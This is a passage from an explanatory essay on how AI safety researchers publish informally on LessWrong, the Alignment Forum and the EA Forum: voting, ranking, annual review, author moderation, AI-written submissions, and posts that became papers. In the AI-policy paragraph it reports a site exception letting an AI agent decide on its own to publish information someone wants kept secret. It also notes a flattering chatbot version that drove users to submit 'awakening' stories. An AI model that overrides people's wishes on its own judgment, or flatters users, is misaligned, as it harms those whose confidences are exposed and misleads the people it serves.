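# Public writing by AI safety researchers: blogs, forums and the value of informal publication

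## What public writing in AI safety consists of and why it counts as a commons

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Another branch, interpretability, is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. AI safety researchers work at universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies, and a fair number work independently.

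Much of the research and argument in AI safety first appears on web forums, personal blogs and social media, and some of it never appears anywhere else. This is informal publication, in which authors make work public without prior peer review. In peer review, chosen experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Informal publications include mathematical notes, experimental results, forecasts, criticism of other people's research plans and reading lists for newcomers. Researchers also write ordinary papers, many of them preprints, which they post online before or without peer review.

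### The venues

LessWrong, the oldest of the main venues, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on overconfidence, wishful thinking and similar faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson launched that blog in November 2006. According to the EA Forum's reference entry on the subject, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a community blog in March 2009 and seeded it with his essays from the older site. AI was part of the motive from the start. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety alone than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping to find and train other researchers.

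Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013. Around 2013 Yudkowsky put most of his effort into fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another leading contributor, moved most of his writing to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. The EA Forum entry lists these departures among the causes of the site's decline. By 2015 LessWrong had a fraction of its former activity, and Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* records that some people declared it dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over from the volunteers who had run the site and relaunched it on new code. Activity recovered once it had full-time developers.

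AI did not dominate the revived site at first. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, a 2022 post, counted the site's posts by subject and found that no core topic made up more than 30% of them in 2021. From April 2022, posts about AI multiplied while the number on other subjects held steady, until the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

Meanwhile, the more mathematical researchers had set up their own forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, opened it to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) described its subject as the difficulty of making machines pursue what their developers intended rather than a stand-in that is easier to specify or measure. Many of the forum's early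 users came from a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. *Welcome New Contributors* excluded human rationality, effective altruism, existential risk and general advances in machine learning unless they bore directly on the technical agenda. These topics made up much of what people discussed on LessWrong.

The LessWrong team then built the Alignment Forum, a successor with a wider technical scope. According to the EA Forum's entry on it, the team announced a trial version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October. The old forum's posts moved to the new site, and its web addresses redirected to the new copies.

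The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI. *EA EDA Looking at Forum Trends across 2023*, an analysis of the site's data, found that AI safety had become the forum's biggest topic that year, while overall engagement fell.

Outside the forums, the writing is more scattered. Researchers keep personal blogs and newsletters, and they argue in threads of short posts on X (formerly Twitter). AI companies publish safety research on their own websites, where they decide what appears and readers usually cannot reply, so the discussion happens elsewhere. An item can appear in several of these places. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a weekly newsletter on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and copies it to LessWrong. The issue of 3 December 2026, *AI #197*, opens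 with links to a government statement, a joint statement by technology companies and a remark on X by a chief executive.

### Why the Alignment Forum is a forum

The Alignment Forum's founders considered the usual central places for a research field to publish, journals and conferences, but chose an online forum instead. *Welcome & FAQ!*, the site's guide, which the team revised in 2021, gives their reasons. It grants that journals and conferences might have been the best means in the past, but argues that a forum allows immediate publication, lets many readers rate quality, and gives every contribution a link that others can share. The founders expected this to help the field develop good standards. That claim needs a separate comparison with peer review.

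They also had a reason specific to alignment. They called the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers had not agreed on what the problem was or what a solution would look like. In such a field, a half-formed thought can be worth sharing. The guide's rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop is welcome as a post, whereas few journals have a section for such ideas.

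A small survey from the trial period somewhat supports this. The team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they read). New theoretical research averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions was nearly as high, at 4.1. The respondents had already agreed to try a forum, so their preferences cannot be generalized to the field as a whole.

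The founders' other aim, bringing in newcomers, was in tension with the first. Habryka writes in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that most sciences have to balance specialist discussion, which assumes a lot of background, with public discussion in which new people can learn and prove themselves. To do both, the team ran two sites on one database. Whatever a member posts on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Members can also promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum, where their authors may then answer comments on them. Each site keeps its own karma, a score based on readers' votes.

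Membership of the Alignment Forum is hard to get. According to the 2021 guide, 50 to 100 people can post without review, and working on alignment professionally, even very well, is not enough to join them. Several existing members must first be excited by a candidate's work. The guide's reason for this bar is that members can promote content, so each acts as a curator for all the others. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly. Their submissions appear on LessWrong at once and join a queue for the Alignment Forum. A decision is due within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection.

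Under this arrangement, a wrongful rejection does little harm. When a journal turns down a good paper, the author has to start again, whereas a post that the Alignment Forum refuses stays public on LessWrong, where forum members may still read it and change their minds. By the forum's third year, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. That is far more people than the membership list could account for, which suggests that non-members do get their work onto the forum through LessWrong.

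### What sort of commons this is

Calling all this a commons makes a specific claim about how it works. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Charlotte Hess, a librarian, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who had spent decades studying shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, applied the idea to knowledge. They define a commons as a resource that a group of people shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off. The term is neutral, since a commons can thrive or fail.

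They start with a grid that sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by subtractability, the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others. A forum contains goods of every type in the grid.

| Type of good | Keeping people out | One person's use leaves less for others | Examples from Hess and Ostrom | On a forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | Hard | Hardly | Useful knowledge, sunsets | The ideas in a post |
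| Common-pool resource | Hard | Yes | Libraries, irrigation systems | Readers' attention, moderators' time |
| Club good | Easy | Hardly | Journal subscriptions | Members' posting rights |
| Private good | Easy | Yes | Doughnuts, personal computers | An author's working hours |

The text itself belongs in the first row. Peter Levine, a contributor to the same volume, traces the point back to Thomas Jefferson, who observed that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". Ten thousand people can read a proof about decision theory without using it up. The best-known story about commons therefore fits badly here. In the biologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", herdsmen who share a pasture each add cattle until they ruin it. Hess and Ostrom reply that Hardin described a pasture with no management, and that many real communities manage theirs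 well. Free access to knowledge does no such damage, even without management. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts that the comparison with physical commons is useful but insists that the two are also fundamentally different, and he is right about the text.

Readers have limited time, though. In *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*, Tomasik (2012) concedes, against his own position, that an author who persuades people to read one essay has persuaded them to read less of somebody else's. Every new post on a crowded front page uses some of that limited attention, and its author gives up nothing in return. Moderators' time is limited too. Someone must read each submission in the Alignment Forum's queue, including the hopeless ones, and write that one sentence.

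An intellectual commons here means a body of ideas and texts that anyone may read and build on, together with the people and rules that maintain it. *Digital commons*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, defines its term by contents, as online knowledge and culture that people share in ways that let everyone use and build on it. For a forum, the definition should also include the people and rules, because a forum can decline while its texts remain available, as LessWrong had by 2016, when the site was moribund but its essays could still be read.

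Ostrom's earlier fieldwork offers a rough test of the Alignment Forum's rules. She found eight features that long-lived commons tended to have and failed ones lacked, including clear boundaries, monitoring of members' conduct, small units nested inside larger ones, and a say in rule changes for the people they affect. The forum has an unusually clear boundary and is nested inside LessWrong almost by design. It does less well at giving the people affected a say. The LessWrong team runs the site, and a board that includes representatives of the main research organisations oversees major decisions, but the guide describes no formal role for the much larger group of contributors who aren't members. It is uncertain how much this matters, because Hess and Ostrom caution that the eight features came from small, homogeneous communities and leave open whether the findings extend to something as large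 and complex as shared knowledge.

Storage is a weak point too. Hess and Ostrom note that printed journals were robust because hundreds of libraries held copies, while a digital journal can depend on a single publisher's decisions. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database and one maintenance team. But outsiders can keep copies of public pages, and Tomasik counts the Internet Archive's automatic captures as a free backup.

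### Who pays for a post and who gains from it

Economists expect people to undersupply public goods, because whoever makes one bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to others. Benefiting without contributing is called free riding, and almost everyone on LessWrong does it. According to a reply to the LessWrong question *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, a typical week had around 40,000 visitors who were not logged in, 4,000 who were, and 400 who left a comment. Reading without contributing does no harm, but readers lose out on posts that nobody writes because the effort would outweigh the author's own benefit.

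Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours writing a clear explanation of a confusing result, and it saves each of its 400 readers half an hour beyond the time spent reading it. Together, the readers save 200 hours. The researcher also benefits, perhaps from a useful correction and an introduction to a colleague, but these are worth 5 hours of work.

- The writer's own balance is 5 − 20 = −15 hours.
- The readers' gain is 400 × 0.5 = 200 hours.
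- The balance for everyone together is 200 + 5 − 20 = 185 hours.

A researcher who considers only their own time and benefit does not write the post, and the group forgoes 185 hours. In general, if a post takes *c* hours to write, gives the writer a benefit worth *b* hours, and saves each of *n* readers *s* hours, it is worth having whenever *b* + *ns* is greater than *c*, but a self-interested author writes it only when *b* alone is greater than *c*. Here 30 readers would be enough to break even. The 400 readers could cover the writer's whole loss if each gave up two and a quarter minutes' worth of value, but a free forum has no ordinary way of collecting it.

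The figure of 200 hours is generous because it assumes that without the post all 400 readers would have struggled on alone. If nine in ten would have found an equally good explanation somewhere else, only 40 readers gain anything, their savings fall to 20 hours, and the total benefit shrinks from 185 hours to 5. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what would have happened without the post. Tomasik applies the same reasoning to his own work. He advises people to be bold with new ideas and more hesitant with old ones, since another introduction to cognitive biases has to improve on the many that already exist.

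People do publish, so either the return *b* must often be larger than 5 hours or authors must care about what readers gain. Tomasik appeals to both explanations. He calls public conversation a public good and lists its benefits in rough order of importance. The first is that strangers with similar interests can discover it. More than half of those who answered a question about how they had found Felicifia, a forum he used, said they had come across it through Google. This is how a researcher without a network finds collaborators. Next, people can link to an old discussion instead of repeating it, and can find it again with a search engine. They also get unexpected feedback, which he thinks may be the most useful kind, because strangers are the people whose ideas an author is least likely to have heard. The last two benefits are preservation and, "mostly for fun", the possibility that a future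 AI might read it all.

Many writers would add that writing an argument down makes it clearer to them. Tomasik allows that forcing oneself to write might sometimes stimulate ideas, but he finds that how much he still has to learn limits his own output, and that reading helps with this more than writing another essay would.

Public writing takes time to draft and can also damage a reputation. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that he had come to give more weight to the risk to an organisation's reputation. His reasons were that some people quote public statements in bad faith to attract attention, many others never revise the first impression they get from the quotation, and a good name helps with hiring and access to experts. He had also found that the feedback he needed often came from insiders who knew a topic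 well. He admitted that a less flattering explanation was partly true: his organisation had valued public discussion when it was an outsider short of information, and valued it less once it could ask people directly. A post can bring an unknown author attention and advice from strangers, but a well-connected author may already have both and have more reputation to lose, so the personal benefit of posting can shrink as an author's audience grows.

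Public comments make less work for their recipients than private messages do. In *Comment, Don't Message*, Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, points out that people feel pressure to answer a private message properly, but can leave a public comment unanswered or let someone else reply. He grants that people have good reasons to write privately, such as fear of harassment.

A forum doesn't necessarily need more posts of every kind. AI writing on LessWrong surged after April 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage, and Tomasik warns that people who feel pressure to produce will publish things they should have abandoned. The scarcest contribution may be upkeep, which brings an author little credit. The Alignment Forum's guide recommends four introductory series to newcomers. In the comments, a reader who had followed the list in late 2021 reported that the first item was a confusing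 place to begin, and another pointed out that the list contained nothing on interpretability. One of the people responsible for the page agreed that it needed work and offered to use any replacement paragraph that someone sent.

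## How a forum comments on, ranks and moderates posts

Most of a forum's upkeep is sorting new posts, and reading lists are a small part of it. LessWrong's users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, or about 13 a day. Unlike a journal, LessWrong does most of its sorting after publication, and the process can take more than a year. Suppose a researcher has run a small interpretability experiment and wants to publish the results there.

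### From draft to publication

Before publishing a post, a researcher can ask for comments on a draft. LessWrong introduced a new post editor in 2026, and authors can share a draft through a link that lets people or AI agents either edit the text or only comment on it. In the LessWrong post that announced the editor, Anthropic's model Claude wrote part of the demonstration directly into the page. Some authors already use models to get their first criticism of a draft. One commenter on the site's 2025 AI policy said that asking a model what a working alignment researcher might think of a still unpublished draft had made it much better.

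Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a line or two in which authors state how sure they are and what they did to check. For example, a researcher might write that they tested one small model over two weekends. The statement is customary but not required. It lets people publish early work without overstating it and helps readers see where to direct their criticism. But nobody checks the statement, and authors give up very little by sounding humble.

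An established user's post goes live immediately. A newcomer's first post waits for a moderator's approval, and the team tells newcomers to think of it as something like a job application. Moderators decide whether a post belongs on the front page. According to LessWrong's FAQ, a front-page post should be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, should not depend on recent events, and should try to explain, not persuade. Any other post remains a "personal blogpost", which readers can find through the author's profile, through the archive, or by ticking a box on the home page.

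The experiment would easily qualify, but a post urging readers to oppose a bill that comes to a vote next month probably wouldn't, however good its arguments. The rule favours explanations that stay relevant over timely advocacy, which is awkward for a field that cares so much about legislation.

### How votes add up

Readers vote on posts and comments. The team asks them to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Votes change the item's karma, and a user's karma is the total karma of everything they have written. Users with more karma have stronger votes because, according to the FAQ, people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new accounts.

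Clicking the vote button once casts a normal vote, and holding it down casts a strong vote. A strong vote's weight rises with the voter's karma, and *Vote Strength*, by jimrandomh, gives the scale.

| Voter's karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
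| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Say that 21 people vote on the experiment in its first four hours, leaving aside the author's own vote.

- Ten users with less than 1,000 karma cast normal upvotes: 10 × 1 = 10.
- Six users with more than 1,000 karma cast normal upvotes: 6 × 2 = 12.
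- A user with 600 karma casts a strong upvote: 5.
- A user with 12,000 karma casts a strong upvote: 9.
- A user with 30,000 karma casts a strong downvote: −10.
- Two users with less than 1,000 karma cast normal downvotes: 2 × −1 = −2.

The score is 10 + 12 + 5 + 9 − 10 − 2 = 24. If every vote counted equally, it would be 18 − 3 = 15. The one experienced critic's vote cancelled out the votes of all ten less established supporters. If that critic had clicked once instead of holding the button, the score would have been 32. The system therefore relies a good deal on experienced users' restraint in voting.

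The strength of a user's strong vote grows much more slowly than their karma, less than tripling between 1,000 and 500,000 karma. A bigger worry may be that karma accumulates with volume, so someone who writes thousands of mildly liked comments ends up with a stronger vote than the author of one superb post. Voters also disagree about what a vote is for. One of the site's moderators guessed, from interviews with users, that 30 to 60% of them vote to move an item toward the score they think it should have. Such a voter may downvote a decent post because they think its score is too high.

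Comments have a score for agreement that is separate from karma, so a reader can upvote a comment for being worth reading and still mark it as wrong. With karma alone, an unpopular objection could end up with the same score as a careless one.

Karma also affects how often people can comment. The site's public code has included automatic limits of three comments a day on other people's posts, both for accounts with under 5 karma and for accounts with under 2,000 karma whose last 20 contributions had a combined score below 1. These limits slow down trolls, but also sincere critics whom readers dislike.

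### Front page, curation and the Alignment Forum

According to the FAQ, LessWrong ranks recent posts with the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news site. The usual published version is

rank = (*p* − 1) / (*t* + 2)^*g*

where *p* is the post's points, *t* is its age in hours, and *g* sets how fast posts sink. The value usually quoted for Hacker News is 1.8. After four hours, the experiment with its 24 points has a rank of 23 / 6^1.8, or about 0.91. A day-old post with 100 points has 99 / 26^1.8, or about 0.28, and appears lower down. That order holds for any *g* of 1 or more.

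With only 8 points after four hours, the experiment would have ranked level with the day-old post and been falling quickly. Fewer people would then have seen it, so fewer could have voted it back up. A post's visibility therefore depends a lot on who happens to be reading in the first few hours.

On the evening of 31 December 2025, according to LessWrong's listing, Anton de la Fuente posted a small interpretability experiment on what makes language models end a conversation. It got 8 points and no comments. Within about 75 minutes of it, a forecast of AI timelines got 147 points and 34 comments, and an update on a research plan got 96 points and 21 comments. New Year's Eve is a bad night to publish, and the study may have deserved no more attention. But the page doesn't show whether readers checked the experiment and found nothing to add or never opened it. Even a hostile comment would have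 been more useful to an author who hoped to have mistakes pointed out.

The most popular posts are seldom reports of experiments. In the LessWrong (2025) listing for that December, the four posts with the most karma were an essay by Yudkowsky on staying sane (491 points), a personal essay about turning 20 in what might be the last years before catastrophe (407), an explanation by the researcher Steven Byrnes of why arguments about the difficulty of alignment strike many people as alien (357), and the site's own fundraising appeal.

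In *Rats just wanna have fun*, DirectedEvolution (2026) used an AI coding tool over a weekend to look for what predicts karma across the whole site. Topic and surface features of the language explained only a little of the variation, the author's identity explained quite a bit more, and all these features together explained about half. Readers liked fun posts, and writers who broke out of a long run of low scores usually did so with something funny or personal. The link between author and karma could mean that well-known names attract votes, but it fits equally well with some people reliably writing better posts. To separate these explanations, someone would have to publish comparable work under unfamiliar names.

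Habryka has written that most of the site's traffic goes to posts more than a year old, which people reach through links, collections and search. By late 2025 the team was rebuilding the home page. An older section listed the latest comments in chronological order, so one new comment could bring a forgotten post back into view. But there were now so many comments that Habryka, who reads the site for about two hours a day, no longer found the section useful. Its replacement is a feed that predicts which old and new posts each reader will want. Habryka called the feed's algorithm "janky" and thought it showed too many old posts.

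A few moderators curate the forum by picking about three front-page posts a week that they consider especially well written, insightful or important. They almost never pick organisational announcements or news. They mark the chosen posts with a star and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 addresses, and typically more than half the recipients opened the email. At this rate, moderators curate about 156 posts a year, equal to 3% of the posts written in 2024. They can draw attention to a good post that voters overlooked, but only if one of them has read it and can judge it.

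If a member promotes a post to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong shows the post's Alignment Forum karma beside an omega symbol, next to its ordinary score. Votes from people with Alignment Forum voting rights change both scores, while other votes change only the ordinary one. Readers can therefore see roughly what specialists thought of the post, although only two or three specialists may vote on a niche one.

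### The annual review

LessWrong's users reassess each calendar year's posts near the end of the following year, so posts from 2024 came up for review in December 2025. *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), the post that opened that round, makes the case for waiting. Every field needs a way to check whether the ideas that excited its members were any good. Mathematicians have proofs and many physicists have decisive experiments, but LessWrong's writers mostly have neither. They can easily rerun machine-learning experiments, but it is often unclear how much the results reveal about the questions that motivated them, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

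The review has three stages. First, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs at least two positive votes to advance. People then spend a month discussing the posts and writing reviews. The organisers want concrete reviews, because "this post is great" doesn't help voters judge a post. For example, a reviewer who sent the post to seven colleagues should report what it helped them understand. Posts with at least one review then go to a final vote.

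Voters can cast stronger votes on a post by using more of their 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. In general, a vote of strength *v* uses *v*(*v* + 1)/2 points, so each extra unit of strength takes one point more than the unit before it. The 500 points are enough for 11 votes of strength 9, or 50 of strength 4. If someone goes over 500, the software scales all their votes down in proportion.

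The organisers also weight votes by karma, multiplying each one by the voter's strong-vote power, so a 9 from someone with 12,000 karma counts for 81 and a 9 from someone with 150 karma counts for 27. The weighting may change the results less than one would expect. In the second annual review, the team compared the ballots of users with over 1,000 karma with the full results and found no major differences among the top ten or so posts, or the top 50.

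LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, which came out in February 2026, shows how few posts survive.

| Stage | Posts | Share of the year's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Chosen for the Best of LessWrong | 50 | 1.0% |

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place and wrote six of the 50. The moderators rely heavily on the vote to decide the final list but reserve some editorial discretion.

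There were 363 voters, of whom 135 cast six or more votes, and 94 people wrote reviews. That is a small group to reassess a year's work on a site with thousands of logged-in visitors a week, and expert reviewers are scarcer still. The organisers singled out Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, for keeping the reviewing going, and noted that the posts she reviewed did not especially attract other reviewers. Without her, some technical posts might have had no expert review.

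The time lag removes some of the advantage of early votes and novelty. According to DirectedEvolution, technically deep posts do better in the annual reviews than in ordinary voting. But people can only nominate posts they remember, and few will remember a post with 8 points and no comments.

The rules also discourage criticism. One review is enough to put a post into the final vote, so the first person to review a post they think is bad helps it qualify. To avoid this, a critic has to wait for somebody else to praise the post. A commenter on the opening post pointed out the problem and suggested letting reviewers flag a review as critical, so that it wouldn't count towards eligibility. A member of the team replied that any review also brings the post back to its admirers' attention.

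Another commenter wanted an "anti-review" to find the posts that had been most popular and most wrong, arguing that a search for the best posts never tries to refute anything. Someone replied that comparing a year's karma with its review results would produce such a list. That comparison would find posts that people stopped admiring, but it would miss mistakes that everyone still believes. If a critical review of a winning post earns at least 10 karma, the site shows the review whenever it features the post. Readers who skim the list of winners therefore see a dissenting view beside a leading post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users.

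The EA Forum borrowed the idea for a review of its first decade, in which users considered which old posts had held up.

### Who polices the comments

LessWrong's moderators enforce sitewide rules, removing spam and banning people who repeatedly make discussion worse. Under the commenting guidelines, everyone should be curious about the other side's reasoning and avoid appealing to authority or group consensus. Since 2018, authors have also been able to moderate the comments under their own posts.

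LessWrong's *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018) set out the original rules, which let users with over 100 karma moderate their personal blogposts and users with over 2,000 moderate everything they wrote, including front-page posts. They first had to choose and display a moderation style. "Easy Going" authors would delete only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors would apply stated rules, and "Reign of Terror" authors would delete whatever they judged annoying or counterproductive. All of these authors could delete a comment with or without a public notice, remove a whole thread without trace, or ban a user from one post or from all their posts.

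The team had hesitated to give authors control of discussions on the front page, which it regarded as a public space that should reflect the whole community. But if authors lost that control when their posts were promoted there, good authors might experience promotion as a punishment. The team also hoped that authors with different standards would compete. It wanted Yudkowsky in particular, and Habryka confirmed in the comments that Yudkowsky's insistence on being able to delete comments had been a big consideration.

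Said Achmiz, a frequent critic whom the team banned years later, objected most to deletions and bans that left no trace. He asked for a public log. Habryka liked the idea, and the site now has one. The log solves only part of the problem, since few people reading a post will look up whether its author has banned anyone.

A deeper objection is that authors have to judge their critics when they are least likely to be fair. An author who is losing an argument can ban the opponent. On many older forums, a moderator who had joined a dispute was expected to leave it to a colleague. Defenders reply that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which more people may read than a comment in a long thread. That's true for a prominent critic with time to spare, but it serves readers of the original post less well because the objection no longer appears beside the claim. The ban may also discourage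 other potential critics.

The case for author control is strongest when the conflict is personal. One moderator described a case in which, the moderator believed, one commenter had stolen money from another. It would be cruel to make the second person read the first one's replies or argue the matter before a moderator every time, and some people would stop posting. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the same site, offers a milder remedy by letting users hide another user's comments from themselves but not from everyone else. The moderator doubted that this would work, comparing it to a group conversation in which one person pretends not to hear another. Achmiz answered that threaded comments are already many separate conversations, any of which an author can ignore, and this seems right for cases of ordinary dislike.

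Author moderation has not achieved the team's main aim. Yudkowsky later commented that it had not attracted him back to LessWrong, and that he hadn't used it to delete what he saw as elaborate misinterpretations because the audience would not sympathise. Part of the difficulty is that posts on LessWrong look like threads on a shared forum, so readers may not realise that they are an author's guests, as they would on a personal blog. They may read five posts in an evening without noticing that each has its own rules.

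### AI-written submissions

By 2025, moderators were spending much of their time on text written by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. In mid-2025 one moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an awakening or hidden pattern they had discovered while talking with a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average closer to 8 a day, up from less than one. Chatbots appear to have sent some of these users to the forum. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

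In the December 2025 fundraising appeal, Habryka wrote that new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's AI rules. A chart showed a jump in rejected posts in March, which Habryka blamed on an unusually flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. New moderation tools, which included an email-style layout and automatic detection of AI text, had cut processing time by about 40%. If that saving applies to each submission, tripling the submissions would still leave moderators with 1.8 times as much work (3 × 0.6).

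Published posts grew much less. The site had 748 in November 2025, compared with a monthly average of about 400 in 2024. About 212 of the 748 came from Inkhaven, a residency that required participants to publish every day. Moderators seem to have rejected most of the extra submissions. These figures come from the team's own fundraising post, but anyone can look through the rejected posts on the site's moderation page.

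The first AI policy, announced on LessWrong in March 2025, allowed established users to write with AI help if they added significant value, vouched for every claim and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. First-time writers could not include AI text at all. AI agents could post only with a human collaborator who took responsibility for the result. Under an exception that still stands, an agent with little-known information may publish it alone, even against someone's wish to keep it secret, if it has carefully concluded that doing so would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

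In practice the rule about style amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else. The 2026 policy is meant to fix this. Authors must now put AI output in a block that names the model. AI output includes text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Light editing is exempt, as are code and AI-assisted research that authors write up in their own words. Software now rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, whoever wrote them, and the team has lowered the threshold.

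The team's reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. When an author writes "I was surprised by this result", readers learn something about the result because a person was surprised, but they learn nothing if a model supplied the sentence. An author who is asked to defend a model's sentence may also discover that they never believed it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy treated very different uses of AI in writing the same way. Nanda often dictates a full draft, has a model tidy it in the style of earlier posts, and edits the result. The rules as written seemed to require AI labels on several of Nanda's widely read posts, and Nanda expected readers to take the label as a sign of low quality. Habryka replied that light editing of dictated text was fine, and a colleague reported that the detector had flagged none of the posts. Nanda then proposed letting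 authors declare that they stood by every word. Habryka didn't trust authors to judge this correctly, and thought even experienced users got it wrong too often. Another moderator wanted a stricter policy that made AI passages look more like quotations, because people who skim might take them for the author's own words.

The EA Forum chose a looser rule on AI use in 2026. Authors must disclose their use of AI, and moderators make low-quality posts less visible, but readers decide whether to read the rest. This leaves more of the filtering to readers, whose attention was already scarce.

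The submissions are also becoming harder to judge. In 2026 a LessWrong moderator reported fewer stories of awakened chatbots and more write-ups of machine-learning experiments that newcomers had run with a chatbot over several months. Many used the vocabulary of interpretability and looked plausible at a glance, but didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were genuine work. A newcomer's sound but modest interpretability study now joins the same queue and may look much the same on a quick reading.

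## How ideas moved from posts into research papers

A post that gets through this sorting has still reached only forum readers. Someone usually has to write a paper about the idea before university researchers and company engineers who never open LessWrong will use it. Four ideas went from posts to papers between 2017 and 2024, and readers can trace each one from the first post to its later use.

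### Goodhart's law in four parts

On 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. A school that pays teachers for high test scores will get high scores, but its pupils may not learn more. AI developers have the same problem, because they train systems on stand-ins for what they want, such as human ratings of answers.

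Garrabrant argued that at least four different things go wrong, and illustrated them with height and basketball.

- **Regressional:** Height predicts skill imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is usually less good than their height suggests.
- **Extremal:** The relationship breaks down at extreme values. The tallest person on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball.
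- **Adversarial:** Players who know that scouts want height lie about theirs.

Regressional errors are the mildest. Suppose a measure *M* equals the true value *G* plus random noise, and that *G* and the noise are independent, with the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. If a candidate scores 4, the best guess for its true value is 2. The score is too high, but the highest scorer is still the best choice. Under extremal errors, the highest scorer can be a bad choice. Garrabrant imagined correlated points inside a circle, with the measure running from left to right and the goal from bottom to top. The rightmost of a few dozen points will probably be fairly high up too, but with a billion points, the rightmost lies at the edge of the circle, where its height is only average.

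Readers supplied many of the basketball examples in Garrabrant's post. One of them also posted a shortened version as a comment, and Garrabrant used its outline for a quick reference at the top of the post. Garrabrant wondered in reply whether LessWrong could add more support for collaboration, and admitted to being much better at having ideas than at writing them up.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, then helped with the writing. The ten-page paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), came out in March, about ten weeks after the post. Garrabrant announced it in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) as a more detailed write-up of the taxonomy. The paper defined a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It gave simple mathematical models of the types and subdivided three of them. An extremal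 failure, for example, can happen because a rough formula fitted to ordinary cases fails outside them, or because the world works differently in extreme cases. The paper also added to the adversarial failures the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

The paper contains no data, so its value depends on whether people find the categories useful. Some readers have complained that "adversarial" is too broad and that Goodhart never had the regressional kind in mind. Manheim replied to a critic under *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* that the paper had already described the adversarial type as needing more work and had clarified the subtypes of extremal and causal Goodhart effects.

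Researchers still use the paper. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites it for the point that optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Großmann also cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved and then reduced performance on the real objective, the same pattern as in Garrabrant's circle.

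### The logit lens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, turns each token into a list of 1,600 numbers. It passes the list through 48 layers that each adjust the numbers, then converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

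In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger tried doing the last step early. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the list of numbers after each layer and converted it into scores as though the model had already finished. If *h* is the list after a given layer, the method is

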